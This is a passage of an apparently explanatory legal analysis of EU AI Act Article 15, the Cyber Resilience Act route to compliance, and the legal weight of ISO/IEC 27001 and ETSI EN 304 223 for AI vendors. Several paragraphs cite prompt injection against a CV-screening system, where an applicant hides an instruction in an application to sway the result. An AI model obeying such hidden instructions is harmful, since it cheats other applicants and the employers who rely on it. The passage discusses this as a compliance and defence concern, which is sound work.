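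The standards available so far give this objection some support. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announces a standard, published on 18 November 2026, that sets out general principles for managing security from design to disposal. More than 30 others are on the way, for products such as routers, browsers and password managers. None of the Commission's examples is an AI system. A vendor could follow the general standard closely and still produce impressive documentation that barely covers the model.

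Legally, such a vendor would not have met the conditions. Its declaration must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, and Article 15(5) includes measures against AI-specific attacks. According to Recital 77, the risk assessment should consider these attacks. If the vendor never examined prompt injection, Article 42(3) does not apply, and an authority can treat the CV screener as non-compliant.

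The reply seems right about the law, but it does not fully address the practical worry. A recital creates no duty of its own, so the reply depends on the condition about the declaration, and nobody outside the vendor has to check that condition before the product goes on sale. Authorities will often learn of a problem only through a complaint or an incident, and an applicant who loses a job to someone who hid an instruction in their application will rarely know there is anything to complain about.

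Employers can make up for some of this by questioning the vendor when they buy a system. The CE marking shows that the vendor claims to comply with EU product law, but not how the vendor dealt with hostile CVs. An employer could ask which attacks the vendor tried, how often they succeeded and whether the test covered the exact model now in use. A vendor that has properly used the Article 12 route should already have the answers in its technical file.

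A provider that shows compliance with Article 15 directly, rather than through the Cyber Resilience Act, can also write a thin risk assessment, and the vendor of a browser-only CV screener has no outside assessor either. The Cyber Resilience Act route does add the danger that the security team will complete familiar product-security paperwork without involving the people who understand the model.

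### What ISO/IEC 27001 and ETSI EN 304 223 give in law

Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor ETSI EN 304 223 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15. Both have been adopted as European standards, and ETSI EN 304 223 deals specifically with AI security, but that does not make either a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A European standard is harmonised only if a standards body adopts it at the Commission's request to support EU product law, and the Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI.

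Both can still provide evidence. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may support the written data procedures that Article 17 requires. It can also help a hospital or cloud provider show that it takes its NIS2 duties seriously. A non-binding annex to the draft AI standard recommends that companies include AI in their information security management systems, so work on ISO/IEC 27001 should still be useful.

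Following the ETSI standard produces more specific evidence, such as records of training data, system prompt changes and tests of released models. A provider could use a table to show which record supports which part of Article 15(5). The provider would still have to explain any gaps, and an authority could decide that the measures were not enough.

A contract can also make a certificate or a standard binding. If an employer's contract requires its vendor to maintain ISO/IEC 27001 certification and the vendor loses it, the employer may have a claim, whether or not the CV screener complies with the AI Act. Conversely, a small manufacturer can comply with Article 15 without a certificate.
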